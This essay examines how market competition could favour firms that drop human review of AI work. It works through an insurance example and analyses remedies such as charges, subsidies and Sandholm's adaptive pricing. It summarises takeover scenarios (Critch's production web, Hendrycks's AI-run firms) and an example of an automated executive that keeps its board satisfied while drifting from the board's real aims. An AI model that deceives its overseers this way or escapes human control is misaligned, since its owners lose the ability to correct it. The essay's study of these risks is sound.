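# Interventions that change which organisations survive when competition favours delegating to AI

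## How competition can favour organisations that delegate to AI

An organisation delegates to AI when it lets an AI system make decisions or do work that its own people would otherwise handle. An insurer might have a model read a claim for a flooded kitchen, set the payout and send the money. Under human review, a person with the time, knowledge and authority to change the system's output checks it before it takes effect. Delegation without that check is unsupervised automation. A clerk who has to approve four hundred payouts an hour lacks the time to check them, so their approval does not count as human review.

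Reviewing an AI's work costs money and takes time, so an organisation that stops doing it may undercut a rival that continues, or answer customers sooner, and grow at that rival's expense. Accounts of AI and competition often describe this as pressure on decision-makers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), for example, describes competition pushing companies to automate labour and cede control to AI even where this serves nobody's interest. But an industry can also move towards unsupervised automation without any manager giving in to pressure, because firms that never reviewed their AI's work gain market share.

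Selection is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some kinds of member grow faster, survive longer or attract more imitators than others. It can happen even if no member changes. Fitness here means the rate at which a kind of organisation grows, survives and attracts imitators relative to its rivals, not its merit. Customers, investors, lenders, insurers, public buyers and regulators all affect fitness, so a remedy for selection has to change what they reward. Persuading managers may do little if those who agree run firms that are shrinking.

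### Selection without anyone choosing

The philosopher Elliott Sober gave a standard illustration in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). A school admits children to a class only if they pass a reading test. The test explains why every child in the class can read, but it didn't teach any of them to read. They learned elsewhere, and would still be able to read if the school had turned them away.

According to Helgeson (2013), *What selection can and cannot explain*, Sober concluded from cases like this one that natural selection cannot even in principle explain why an individual organism has the traits it has. Philosophers have argued about that (Helgeson was defending Sober against Bence Nanay), but the argument about organisations needs only the weaker point that a group's composition can change without any member changing. For example, if every large insurer in an industry now delegates, each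 of them may always have done so.

Sober also distinguished selection *for* a trait, where having the trait causes its bearers to do better, from selection *of* a trait, where its bearers merely do better on average. Insurers without human review might be growing because they are young firms with modern software. If so, the lack of review isn't causing their growth, and a rule forcing them to add it would barely slow them. The worry about delegation therefore depends on there being selection for dropping review, meaning that dropping it is part of why these firms grow.

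Economists had a version of the idea much earlier. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected to the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. Under uncertainty every action has a range of possible outcomes, so a manager cannot use "maximise profit" to choose between them. He proposed looking at results instead, because firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning, if any, led to their actions. To survive, a firm need only do better than its actual competitors, even if none of them is performing well.

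In his illustration, thousands of travellers set out from Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If someone then moves the petrol to a different road, the travellers stranded there start moving again and the pattern of traffic changes, although no driver has changed route.

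In another of his cases, wages rise, and every businessman who answers a questionnaire says that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour relative to capital now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive, and the industry's average use of labour falls anyway. In the same way, if the cost of human review rose, the share of work that people review would fall even if every manager reported being committed to review.

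Alchian made this model deliberately extreme. He accepted that people in firms plan and act on purpose, and he then added trial and error and the imitation of whatever successful firms seem to have in common. He also showed how long luck can last, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. By the same reasoning, a delegating insurer's decade of prosperity is weak evidence that delegation is profitable, unless we also know how many other insurers delegated and failed.

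The economist Sidney Winter later objected that Alchian had neglected how successful behaviour persists and spreads. If a firm prospers without knowing why, its rivals do not know what to copy. This seems less of a problem for delegation than for most business practices, since a competitor can often find out that a firm has stopped checking its AI's output, and can buy similar software and do the same. Winter also objected that weak competition selects only weakly, which may limit how far this argument applies in real markets.

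### Three conditions

Selection changes a population only under certain conditions, which are usually stated as the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin put them. In his 1985 wording, quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, the members of a species vary, the variation is partly heritable (offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Lewontin considered the three conditions together necessary and sufficient. Whether a particular population meets them is a separate question.

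Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, restates the conditions for natural selection without the biology. Variation stays the same. Heredity becomes retention, meaning that later versions tend to resemble earlier ones. Differential fitness means that variants propagate at different rates, by whatever route. Offspring aren't necessary, because the Price equation, the standard mathematical description of how a trait's frequency changes, requires only some similarity between one iteration and the next. In one of his examples, Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which it built on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's design spread because a rival copied it.

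Hendrycks applies the conditions mainly to AI systems. These systems differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new ones from old ones or at least reuse architectures and training data, and users adopt some far more than others. Firms appear in his argument as adopters. In a scenario he labels fictional and speculative, people at first check AI outputs carefully, but after months or years without a correction, companies remove the checks to be more efficient. They then delegate larger and vaguer tasks and give AI systems access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. In this scenario, companies that resist delegating lose out to competitors that delegate.

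It is easy to confuse the population of AI systems, which spread when firms adopt them, with the population of firms, which grow when adopting AI is profitable. Measures that change which organisations survive act on the firms. Lewontin's conditions apply fairly well to firms, and Alchian had already suggested imitation as the counterpart of heredity, innovation as that of mutation and positive profits as that of natural selection. For example, insurers differ in whether they review claims, an insurer's practice this year resembles its practice last year, and new insurers copy established ones.

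That leaves differential fitness, and most of the argument depends on whether firms that drop review grow faster than firms that keep it. For a lot of work they probably will, if AI becomes cheaper, more efficient and more reliable than human labour, as Hendrycks expects. His evidence on competition and safety is mostly about how AI systems themselves have changed. IBM's chess program Deep Blue ran on explicit rules that people could inspect, and developers gave up that transparency for the better performance of deep learning, in which a system learns from data and nobody writes the rules. This supports the claim that developers will trade safety properties for performance, but it doesn't show whether an insurer without reviewers will outgrow one with them.

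### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how large a difference in growth the argument needs. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real market.

In a simple example, firms charge $10 to handle an insurance claim. Handling a claim costs $9 with human review and $8 without it, and customers either can't tell the difference or don't care. Every firm reinvests all its profit, and expanding capacity by one claim a year costs $10. A firm that keeps human review earns $1 a claim, so the profit from ten claims lets it handle one more, and it grows 10% a year. A firm that delegates to AI without review earns $2 a claim and grows 20% a year.

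Start with 1,000 claims a year, of which delegating firms handle 100 and reviewing firms 900. A year later the figures are 120 and 990, and the delegating share has gone from 10% to 10.8%. After two years they are 144 and 1,089, a share of 11.7%. Each year the ratio of delegated to reviewed claims rises by the same factor, 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09. In general, if $s_t$ is the delegating share after $t$ years and $g_D$ and $g_R$ are the growth rates of delegating and reviewing firms,

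$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\left(\frac{1+g_D}{1+g_R}\right)^t$$

The ratio begins at 1 to 9 and has to reach 1 to 1, so the factor has to compound to 9:

$$t = \frac{\ln 9}{\ln(1.2/1.1)} \approx 25 \text{ years}$$

The delegating share is about 21% after ten years, 39% after twenty and 49% after twenty-five. Growing from 50% to 90% takes roughly another twenty-five years.

No manager changes policy in this example, and the reviewing firms' volume still grows almost elevenfold over the period. The example is unrealistic because the whole market grows about nineteenfold, and demand for claims handling would run out long before that. Firms would then presumably compete on price. At $9 a claim, the reviewing firms earn nothing and cannot expand, while the delegating firms still earn $1 a claim and grow 10% a year. Below $9, the reviewing firms lose money on every claim. In a market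 that has stopped growing, the shift to delegation would therefore come from reviewing firms closing.

The twenty-five years depend heavily on the assumptions. In the table, each row changes one thing and leaves the rest of the example alone.

| Change to the example | Yearly growth, reviewing and delegating firms | Years until delegating firms have half the market |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% and 20% | 25 |
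| Unreviewed handling costs $8.50 | 10% and 15% | 49 |
| Unreviewed handling costs $5 | 10% and 50% | 7 |
| Firms reinvest only half their profit | 5% and 10% | 47 |
| Delegating firms start with 1% of the market | 10% and 20% | 53 |
| Each year 2% of reviewed business switches to delegation | 10% and 20%, before switching | 13 |

In the last row, firms can also choose to switch to delegating. If one reviewing firm in fifty gives up review each year to imitate the delegating firms, the time roughly halves. That rate would presumably rise as the delegating firms became more visibly successful. Imitation therefore adds to the effect of competition, and data on market shares alone would not separate the two.

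The firm's advantage also depends on who pays for its mistakes. Suppose unreviewed handling leads to wrong decisions that do $1 of damage per claim on average. If the firm pays for this through refunds and lawsuits, it loses its cost advantage and grows no faster than its rivals. If the damage instead falls on people whose valid claims it refused and who never appeal, the firm still grows at 20%. Even then, the gap would close if customers could recognise reviewed handling and would pay $1 more for it. The example assumes that the firm pays for none of the damage and that customers pay nothing extra for review, which is the worst case for the reviewing firms.

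### Why the result might matter

One reason to care about delegation to AI is that a human reviewer can catch a wrong decision before it hurts someone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*: institutions serve people partly because they depend on human labour and thought. People steer economies and states openly through consumer choice and voting, but this dependence also pulls institutions towards what people want without anyone intending it. An insurer that needs adjusters has to employ people who can object to a cruel rule, be slow to apply it or quit. If the insurer no longer needs adjusters, that check disappears. Consumer choice and voting may weaken too, since consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Kulveit and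 colleagues expect competition to drive the change, with firms that keep strict human oversight at a significant disadvantage.

This argument concerns a possible future and is hard to test. Kulveit and colleagues say that people overlook the effect because nobody has ever seen it absent. They also grant that states and economies that relied entirely on human labour have produced atrocities, so this reliance at most limits how badly things go. How much weight to give the argument depends on whether law and elections could hold institutions to human interests without that reliance.

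Human review also cannot make an organisation depend on people in the way the argument requires. An insurer with ten conscientious reviewers checking the hardest cases out of a million has some protection against bad payouts, but it hardly depends on people in that way. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even close oversight would preserve human influence, because AI labour is likely to be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to follow.

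## Why persuasion and voluntary agreement may not be enough

The obvious way to keep human review is to convince managers that it matters, or to get firms to promise one another that they will keep it. Either might work for a while. The doubt about relying on them comes from an argument with four premises, of which the first three are the conditions for selection applied to firms:

- Organisations differ in how much they delegate without review.
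- The difference persists, both within an organisation and in those that copy it.
- Organisations that delegate without review grow faster than organisations that keep it.
- New delegators keep appearing, because people found new firms, managements change and firms imitate each other.

If all four premises hold, the share of unchecked work will rise even though many managers would prefer otherwise, and managers who hold back will mostly lose their market share to those who don't. The premise about new delegators matters only where every firm has agreed to keep reviewing work. If some firms delegate from the start, the other three premises are enough.

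It seems safe to assume that organisations differ. In a July 2024 McKinsey survey, published in March 2025, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that employees checked all of its output before use. A similar share said that employees checked 20% or less. The differences could plausibly persist, partly because an insurer, for example, can dismiss its reviewers in a month but would need much longer to hire and train new ones. The premise about growth is the most open to doubt.

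### Bostrom's version of the argument

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, applies this reasoning to an imagined population of people whose minds run as software. They can buy specialised modules for arithmetic, language and eventually decisions about their own lives. Some prefer to keep doing these things themselves, but they are less efficient than the people who outsource, so they are gradually outcompeted. Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep consciousness and the activities that make life worth living. If only some people choose that life, those who do whatever makes them multiply fastest will prevail, even if they begin as a small minority.

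He thinks there is no strong reason to believe that evolution would run in this direction by default, or that it wouldn't, and he asks what people could do if it did. He sees two possible remedies: stop the fast-spreading variants from arising, or change the conditions so that the eudaemonic agents spread instead.

Trying to persuade every manager is an attempt to stop the variants that competition favours from arising. Bostrom thinks this can only be an auxiliary measure, because the starting population probably contains some people who would happily outsource everything, and preventing new ones from ever appearing might take a frozen society that forbids experiment. In insurance, it would mean convincing every existing insurer, and then every founder of a new one, indefinitely. Hendrycks's optimistic scenario for AI also depends on limiting variation. A single laboratory, staffed entirely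 by trustworthy researchers, supplies nearly the whole market, so selection has little to act on. He considers this scenario highly improbable.

Bostrom also points out that less efficient agents may either run out of resources and die out or survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as a shrinking fraction of the whole. In the insurance example, reviewing firms lose market share while the market grows and close once it stops growing. A small surviving group of reviewing insurers may be enough if the concern is that some people will always want a person to look at their claim, but if the concern is that institutions as a whole will stop depending on people, what matters is their share of the market.

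The analogy with firms is loose because firms grow much more slowly. Bostrom's software people could double their numbers in days or less, whereas a delegating insurer growing at 20% a year takes almost four years to double, which gives managers, voters and courts time to respond.

### Processes that do not depend on who takes part

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) starts from competition among companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the rest carry on and the straggler catches up. The group arrives even though different people lead at different moments. He adds that to keep one member away from the restaurant, it can be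 easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk that one person out of it.

His main illustration is a set of stories about what he calls the production web. In one version, companies buy software that recommends business decisions and then find that it can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated ones trade mainly with each other, faster than people can follow, and eventually use up resources that humans need to live. In another version, engineering is automated first and management follows. In a third, banks keep up by automating too, whereas in the earlier versions companies abandon them for digital currencies. All three end the same way. Only the early part of these stories bears on human review, and readers can take that part seriously without accepting the extinction at the end.

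Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop in which slower ways of producing lose out to faster ones, whichever company uses them. He concludes that correcting or shutting down one AI system or one company will not be enough to stop such a process. He sees strengthening people's preferences and reducing competitive pressure as complementary, and arguably both necessary. He also acknowledges that nobody has worked out what level of pressure would be tolerable in a given industry.

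Several replies to the post objected that competition could explain full automation but not why the shareholders in its scenario end up with nothing, which would also require badly behaved AI. They argued that a company whose AI managers faithfully served its shareholders would also automate fully, trade with the other automated companies and produce about as efficiently as they did. Its shareholders could then spend the proceeds on whatever they valued.

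This seems a strong objection to the extinction story, but it gives no reason to expect human review to survive. It implies that companies would drop review even if every AI system did exactly what its owners wanted. Whether that is bad depends on what review was for. Owners who get what they want may be content, but a claimant whose valid claim the insurer refused has lost the person who might have noticed that it was valid.

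The two sides also disagree about how much growth people give up by caring about something else. One reply considers someone who saves 95% of their income while the average is 99%, and estimates that their share of the economy will have fallen by only about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is nearer a third.) If the loss is that small, people could keep their values more or less forever. In the insurance example the loss is much larger. Review adds only $1 to an $8 cost, but that dollar is half of the delegating firm's profit, so a firm that pays for review grows half as fast. A modest review cost matters more in industries where profit margins are normally small.

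In the same discussion, the story was defended with the example of a company whose board at first meets its automated chief executive regularly and corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them, perhaps after the system has warned that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but no board can make that happen. Critics answered that a system which keeps its board satisfied while drifting from what the board really wants was never faithful. That may be right, but a board that gives up its meetings to save time also gives up human review, which exists partly to catch such drift.

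### What persuasion achieves in the insurance example

In the running example, where delegating insurers grow 20% a year and reviewing insurers 10%, the delegating share rises from 10% to half in about 25 years. Suppose a campaign persuades half of the delegating insurers to restore review before the process starts, and they keep their word. The delegating share is now 5%, a ratio of 1 to 19, which has to grow nineteenfold:

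$$t = \frac{\ln 19}{\ln(1.2/1.1)} \approx 34 \text{ years}$$

The campaign has delayed the half-way point by about nine years. A second campaign that halved the share again would delay it by a little over eight more. Delaying it by a century would require a starting share of roughly one claim in 6,000. Persuasion of this kind changes the starting share but not the growth rates, so each further delay of about eight years requires campaigners to win over half of those not yet persuaded.

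Persuasion can also be continuous. Suppose that each year, after the firms have grown, a fraction $c$ of the delegating business converts to review and never goes back. Delegated claims then grow by a factor of $1.2(1-c)$ a year. When delegators are rare, converts add almost nothing to the reviewing firms, which grow by 1.1. The delegators lose ground if $1.2(1-c) < 1.1$, which means that $c$ must exceed

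$$c^* = 1 - \frac{1.1}{1.2} = \frac{1}{12} \approx 8.3\%$$

In general the threshold is $(g_D - g_R)/(1+g_D)$, where $g_D$ and $g_R$ are the growth rates of delegating and reviewing firms. If persuasion stays above that level every year, the delegating share falls towards zero without any change in prices or laws.

Weaker persuasion still limits the delegators' share. As that share grows, converting the same fraction of delegators each year adds proportionally more to the reviewing side, so the share stops rising before it reaches 100%. With these growth rates it settles at $1-12c$, where $c$ is the fraction converted each year. Converting 5% of delegators a year keeps the share below 40% indefinitely and leaves it at 18% after 25 years, compared with 49% without conversion. Converting 2% a year lets it rise towards 76%.

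Both results assume that nobody relapses. This is a strong assumption, because a converted insurer's profit falls from $2 a claim to $1 while its delegating rivals grow twice as fast. Bostrom notes more generally that if eudaemonic agents occasionally turn into the other kind, at least an equal flow must go the other way. Because the reviewing group is much larger here, offsetting even a low relapse rate requires converting a large share of delegators. Suppose that 2% of reviewed business switches to delegation each year, as in one variant of the earlier example. Holding the delegating share at 10% then requires converting 24% of delegators a year, compared with 7.5% if nobody relapses. Holding it at 5% requires converting about 43%, so persuasion becomes harder to sustain as the delegating share falls.

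The share of delegating firms that persuaders must convert each year also rises as AI gets cheaper. If handling a claim without review cost $5, delegating firms would grow 50% a year and persuaders would have to convert more than 27% of them annually. At $8.50, they would have to convert only a little over 4%. Persuasion is therefore most likely to work where AI saves little.

### Agreements among competitors

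Firms can try to bind each other instead of relying on each manager's conviction, but a group of English pottery manufacturers decided in 1863 that this wouldn't work. Marx reports in *Capital Volume One* that 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for legislation on matters such as children's working hours. He quotes them as writing that they deplored the evils of the trade but could not prevent them by "any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers". He cites the first report of the Children's Employment Commission, a government inquiry.

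By their own account, the petitioners did not need to be persuaded. Marx takes their petition as evidence that the treatment of workers does not depend on the individual employer's good or ill will, because competition acts on each employer as an external force.

The memorial is weaker evidence than Marx suggests. Employers under investigation had an obvious reason to blame competition for practices that also made them money. Large firms may have expected a law to hurt their smaller rivals more than it hurt them. The passage Marx quotes records a belief that an agreement would fail, but mentions no agreement the firms had tried. The signatories were probably a minority of the trade. The commission's report counted 180 earthenware and china factories in North Staffordshire, according to the local-history page *Scriven's Report on Child Labour in the pottery industry in 1840*, although one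 firm could own several.

The government was in no hurry to legislate. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, told the Commons on 11 June 1863 that he had no present intention of proposing a bill, since the commission's report had reached him only two days earlier. The Earl of Shaftesbury brought the report before the Lords on 24 July. Parliament then extended the Factory Acts, which limited working hours, to all earthenware makers.

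In Marx's other case, the agreement did go ahead. In 1871 the cotton manufacturers of Blackburn, facing a rise in the price of cotton, agreed to run their mills for shorter hours until about the end of November. The richer manufacturers, who both spun and wove, used the fall in output to expand their business at the expense of the small employers. The small employers then urged their workers to agitate for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign. Cheating wasn't the only problem. The same restraint hurt some firms more than others, so the agreement itself changed which firms grew.

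An insurance agreement could go wrong in the same way. A pledge to have a person check every claim would cost little for an insurer that handles a few large commercial claims but a great deal for one that handles millions of small ones. An insurer that never signed would gain at the expense of both. *The AI Layoff Trap* presents a related economic model of firms that replace workers with AI, in which no voluntary agreement among the firms is self-enforcing.

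Voluntary agreements can hold if the penalty for breaking them is large enough. Suppose the insurers set up a body that inspects members and reliably collects $1 for every claim that a member settles without review. A member that delegates then makes a profit of $1 a claim instead of $2, grows no faster than the others, and has no reason to cheat. The penalty works by changing relative growth, as a tax would, so it belongs with fitness-altering interventions even though no government is involved. But the agreement binds only those who join, and competition authorities may object to rivals who penalise each other for cutting costs.

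Nor does passing a law guarantee a penalty. Between 1802 and 1833 Parliament passed five labour laws without voting any money for officials to enforce them, and Marx calls them a dead letter. A law like that leaves growth rates where they were, and so depends on the goodwill of employers as much as a pledge does. (Bostrom thinks that the difficulty recurs among states, so that only a worldwide authority could control it.)

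### Persuading customers and investors instead

Campaigners could also try to persuade the selectors, meaning the customers, investors, insurers and others whose choices set growth rates, rather than the people who run the firms. The growth gap closes if every customer will pay $1 more for review. If only half of a reviewing insurer's customers would pay that, it would earn $1.50 a claim on average and grow 15% a year, and the half-way point would move from 25 years to about 52. Because this delay comes from a change in growth rates, campaigners wouldn't have to win new converts every eight years. But they would have to keep the customers convinced, and half of all customers is a much larger audience than half of a few delegating firms.

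Investors can do something similar. A reviewing insurer with 1,000 claims a year earns $1,000, enough to expand by 100 claims. Another $1,000 a year from investors would let it expand by 200 and keep pace with a delegating firm. Those investors would earn about 10%, compared with 20% from the delegating firm.

Bostrom raises this general difficulty in explaining why markets may fail to preserve eudaemonic lives. If the survival of something is a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for it, each person can see that their own contribution makes almost no difference, and too few contribute. A million people might all want human judgement to survive in insurance and still all buy the cheaper policy. Someone whose kitchen has flooded may pay to have a person read their claim, because they benefit directly. But the wider benefit, that insurers go on employing people who can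 object to a cruel rule, goes equally to customers who never paid.

### How strongly markets select

The insurance example assumes that a cost advantage quickly leads to growth, but real markets are often slower. A reviewer who otherwise praised Critch's post highly objected that its stories assume efficiency, when large companies can remain inefficient for a long time and customers can push back.

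Chad Syverson's 2011 survey *What Determines Productivity?* reports that within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity typically makes about 1.9 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. These gaps also persist from year to year. When researchers predict a plant's productivity from its level a year earlier, the coefficient is usually between 0.6 and 0.8, so a third or less of a lead would remain after five years if the same rate of decay continued.

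The difference between insurers with costs of $9 and $8 is small compared with a gap of that size, so they could plausibly coexist for decades. But Syverson's survey also finds that less productive businesses are reliably more likely to close, so selection does operate, though loosely. A lead can also fade because rivals copy what produced it. If the lead came from dropping review, its disappearance might mean that every insurer had dropped review.

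In a 2008 paper, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson used American census data on plants making nearly identical products, such as ready-mixed concrete, sugar and cardboard boxes, to separate physical efficiency from price. Both efficiency and demand affected which plants survived, and demand had the larger effect. If claims handling is similar, an insurer with loyal customers can carry the cost of review for a long time, which is a reason to think that persuading customers does more than persuading managers.

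Evidence on AI itself is harder to apply. Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), used employees' résumés to measure how much American firms invested in AI. Firms that invested more had faster growth in sales, employment and market value. Most of this growth seems to have come from new products, and the faster hiring suggests that it did not come from cutting labour costs. The data predate the spread of generative AI, and a firm can invest in AI and still check its output. The finding would therefore support the claim that competition favours firms that adopt AI, but it leaves open whether competition favours firms that stop checking AI's output. A direct test would compare the growth of similar firms that all use AI but differ in whether a person checks its output.

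### What managers choose in the meantime

If selection is slow, managers' choices matter a good deal in the meantime. In the insurance example, the growth difference alone raises the delegating share from 10% to 21% in ten years. If both kinds of firm instead grow at the same rate, but 2% of reviewed business switches to delegation each year because managers copy one another, the share reaches 26%. With both effects, it reaches 40%. Over a decade, persuading managers not to switch would therefore prevent more delegation than removing the growth difference would. Over longer periods the reverse is true, because the growth difference compounds, while switching alone adds less each year as fewer reviewing firms remain.

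This makes persuasion a reasonable way to gain time for slower measures, particularly while customers and regulators are still learning how often unreviewed systems go wrong. It is less useful as a lasting remedy.

Some managers may also delegate for reasons unrelated to competition. They may believe that the AI is more accurate than their staff, want to look modern, or be following a consultant's advice. If delegation brings no growth advantage in their industry, selection does not favour it and persuasion works. A manager who changes their mind stays in business on equal terms, so the share of organisations that delegate follows managers' opinions. If a manager is right that the AI is more accurate, there may be little reason to persuade them not to delegate.

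Managers' accounts can't settle whether competition is the main reason an industry delegates to AI, since managers can say "our competitors left us no choice" to justify a decision they wanted to make anyway. Organisations with few or no competitors, such as tax offices, courts and local water monopolies, would offer a better clue. If they abandon human review about as quickly as insurers do, then competition is probably not the main cause, and budgets, beliefs or fashion deserve more attention.

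## Changing relative growth rates, and how such measures are evaded

If competition drives an industry to give up human review, a remedy has to act on growth rates. A fitness-altering intervention is any measure that changes how fast organisations that keep human review grow, or how long they survive, relative to those that delegate to AI. Such measures can come from outside government, as when a bank charges delegating firms more interest. An unenforced code of ethics doesn't qualify, because it leaves growth rates unchanged.

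### The parity condition

In the running example, a claim costs $9 to handle with human review and $8 without it. Delegating insurers grow 20% a year, while those that keep human review grow 10%. The parity condition is how large an intervention must be for both kinds of firm to grow at the same rate.

Let $\tau$ be a charge on each unreviewed claim, $\sigma$ a subsidy on each reviewed claim and $\pi$ the extra amount that customers pay for review. If $c_R$ and $c_D$ are the costs of handling a claim with and without review, reviewing firms keep pace when

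$$\tau + \sigma + \pi \ge c_R - c_D$$

Here the charge, subsidy and premium must add up to at least $1. A $1 charge alone is enough, and so is a 40-cent charge with a 30-cent subsidy and a 30-cent premium. A smaller total only slows the growth in delegating firms' market share. A 50-cent charge, for example, roughly doubles the 25 years they would otherwise need to reach half the market.

At the start of the example, reviewing firms handle 900 claims a year and delegating firms 100. Charging delegating firms $1 per claim raises $100 in the first year, while subsidising reviewing firms by $1 per claim costs the treasury $900, and that bill grows by 20% a year as the subsidised firms expand. Charging the rare kind of firm is much cheaper than subsidising the common kind, which is a reason to act while delegating firms are still rare.

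Equal growth also only prevents the delegating share from rising through faster growth. If the measure arrives when that share is 40%, it stays at 40%, and it can still rise if reviewing firms copy delegating ones. Suppose that 2% of reviewed business switches to delegation each year, and that reviewing firms grow 10% a year before the switching. To keep the delegating share at half, existing delegating business can grow by only 5.6% a year. To keep it at a tenth, that business has to shrink by 12% a year, because the business switching over is large relative to the small delegating group. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because firms would have less reason to copy delegators who no longer did better than other firms.

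### Bostrom's two options and his list of policies

Bostrom would use his first remedy, stopping the fitter variants from arising, only where doing so takes few resources and is ethically acceptable, and where the harm is clear and specific. His example is a law against building powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values. He relies mainly on the second remedy, to "modify the fitness function" so that the variants people value do well.

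Bostrom thinks it misleading to describe changing the fitness function as "helping the weak and unfit", since laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already help to determine who is fit. For example, if the delegating insurer's unreviewed decisions wrongly refuse some claims, the insurer is fitter than its rivals only as long as those claimants cannot force it to pay.

The crudest policy he compares is a ban on outsourcing, which is costly because he assumes that outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many tasks. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise the types worth keeping. People would then still outsource the tasks where it brings the greatest return, and the authority could set the tax high enough for the favoured type to thrive. He does not think every niche has to favour that type. Many other types are harmless or useful, and may add to the total stock of resources,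 so only those that threaten to shrink the favoured type's niches need attention. An insurer whose AI sorts the post without review, for example, would not.

Delegation may not save the most on tasks where people can best be spared, though the argument for a tax assumes it does. Suppose dropping review saves $30 on a disability claim, which takes a person an hour to read, and 20 cents on a claim for a cracked phone screen. A flat charge of $1 per unreviewed claim would keep people checking phone screens and leave the disability claims to AI. To avoid this, the charge has to reflect the harm that an unreviewed decision might do.

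### Four levers

Measures can change firms' relative growth rates by affecting their costs, demand for what they sell, the entry and exit of firms, and what firms copy from each other.

| Lever | Typical measures | What achieves parity in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Tax on unreviewed claims, subsidy for reviewed ones | $1 a claim |
| Demand | Labels, purchasing rules | Customers pay $1 more for a reviewed claim |
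| Entry and exit | Licences, mandates, reserved markets | Regulators close one-twelfth of delegating business each year |
| Copying | Publishing firms' error rates, requiring notice before a firm dismisses its reviewers | Nothing, unless delegating firms switch back |

The one-twelfth is the same share of delegating business that persuaders had to convert each year. A universal mandate closes all delegating business at once or forces it to convert. A purchasing rule can also work without a premium, by reserving some customers for reviewing firms. Reviewing firms that serve those customers don't have to match the growth of delegating firms elsewhere.

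Slowing the rate at which firms copy delegation from each other cannot achieve parity, because delegating firms still grow at 20% and reviewing firms at 10%. It is still worth doing, because over a decade copying can shift more business to delegation than the difference in growth does.

### Setting a charge without knowing the firms

An authority that wants to charge for unreviewed work doesn't know how much each firm saves by dropping review, and the firms have reason to mislead it. *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2004) works out when an authority can manage without this knowledge, using a model in which each agent in a large population chooses one action from a short list.

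An agent's payoff from action $i$ is $F_i(x) + \theta_i$. The first part depends on $x$, the shares of the population choosing each action, and is the same for everyone who chooses $i$. It captures what agents do to one another, as when drivers delay other drivers. The second part is private and varies between agents. A planner knows the function $F$ but nothing about anyone's $\theta$. The planner can put a price on an action but cannot treat individuals differently in any other way. Sandholm's price for action $i$ is

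$$P_i(x) = -\sum_j x_j \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

This is the harm that one more agent choosing $i$ does to everyone else, given what everyone is doing now. The classical remedy, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, sets the price at the harm agents would do in the efficient state, the one with the highest total payoff. A planner who doesn't know the agents' preferences cannot calculate that state. Sandholm's price changes with behaviour, so the planner doesn't need to.

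He proves that if total common payoffs, $\sum_i x_i F_i(x)$, form a concave function, then efficient behaviour is globally stable whatever the private payoffs turn out to be. This means that the population ends up there from any starting point. A concave function has one peak, which may be flat, and no lower peaks where a population could get stuck.

The proof has two steps. With the price in place, an agent's payoff from an action equals what that action adds to the total payoff of the whole population, so agents who switch to gain more tend to raise the total. Concavity then guarantees that the total has only one maximum. The result covers any smooth adjustment process in which better-paying actions gain users on average and which doesn't stop while someone could still gain by switching. The planner therefore doesn't have to know how firms make decisions.

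#### An example with two actions

Suppose that each insurer either reviews its claims or delegates them, and that the saving from delegating varies evenly across insurers from nothing to $2 a claim. Unreviewed decisions harm claimants, who do not make this choice, but Sandholm extends the theorem to cover harm to outsiders. Assume that this harm rises with the square of the share of insurers that delegate, because an ombudsman can correct a few wrong refusals but not many. Averaged over all claims, the harm is $1 a claim if every insurer delegates and 25 cents if half do.

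Without a charge, every insurer delegates. Savings and harm both average $1 a claim, so society gains nothing. The planner's charge equals the harm from one more unreviewed claim, which is $2 multiplied by the share of insurers delegating. At full delegation the charge is $2, the most any insurer saves, so insurers go back to reviewing and the charge falls. When half of them delegate, the charge is $1. Exactly half of the insurers save more than that, so nobody wants to switch. Averaged over all claims, savings are now 75 cents and harm is 25 cents, and the difference of 50 cents is the largest possible. If only 10% of insurers delegate at the start, the charge is 20 cents, so more of them start delegating until half do.

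Now suppose AI improves, so that savings range up to $4, and the planner doesn't notice. More insurers delegate, which raises the charge until the industry settles with two-thirds delegating and a charge of $1.33. That is again the best available outcome. If the planner had fixed the charge at $1, three-quarters would have delegated.

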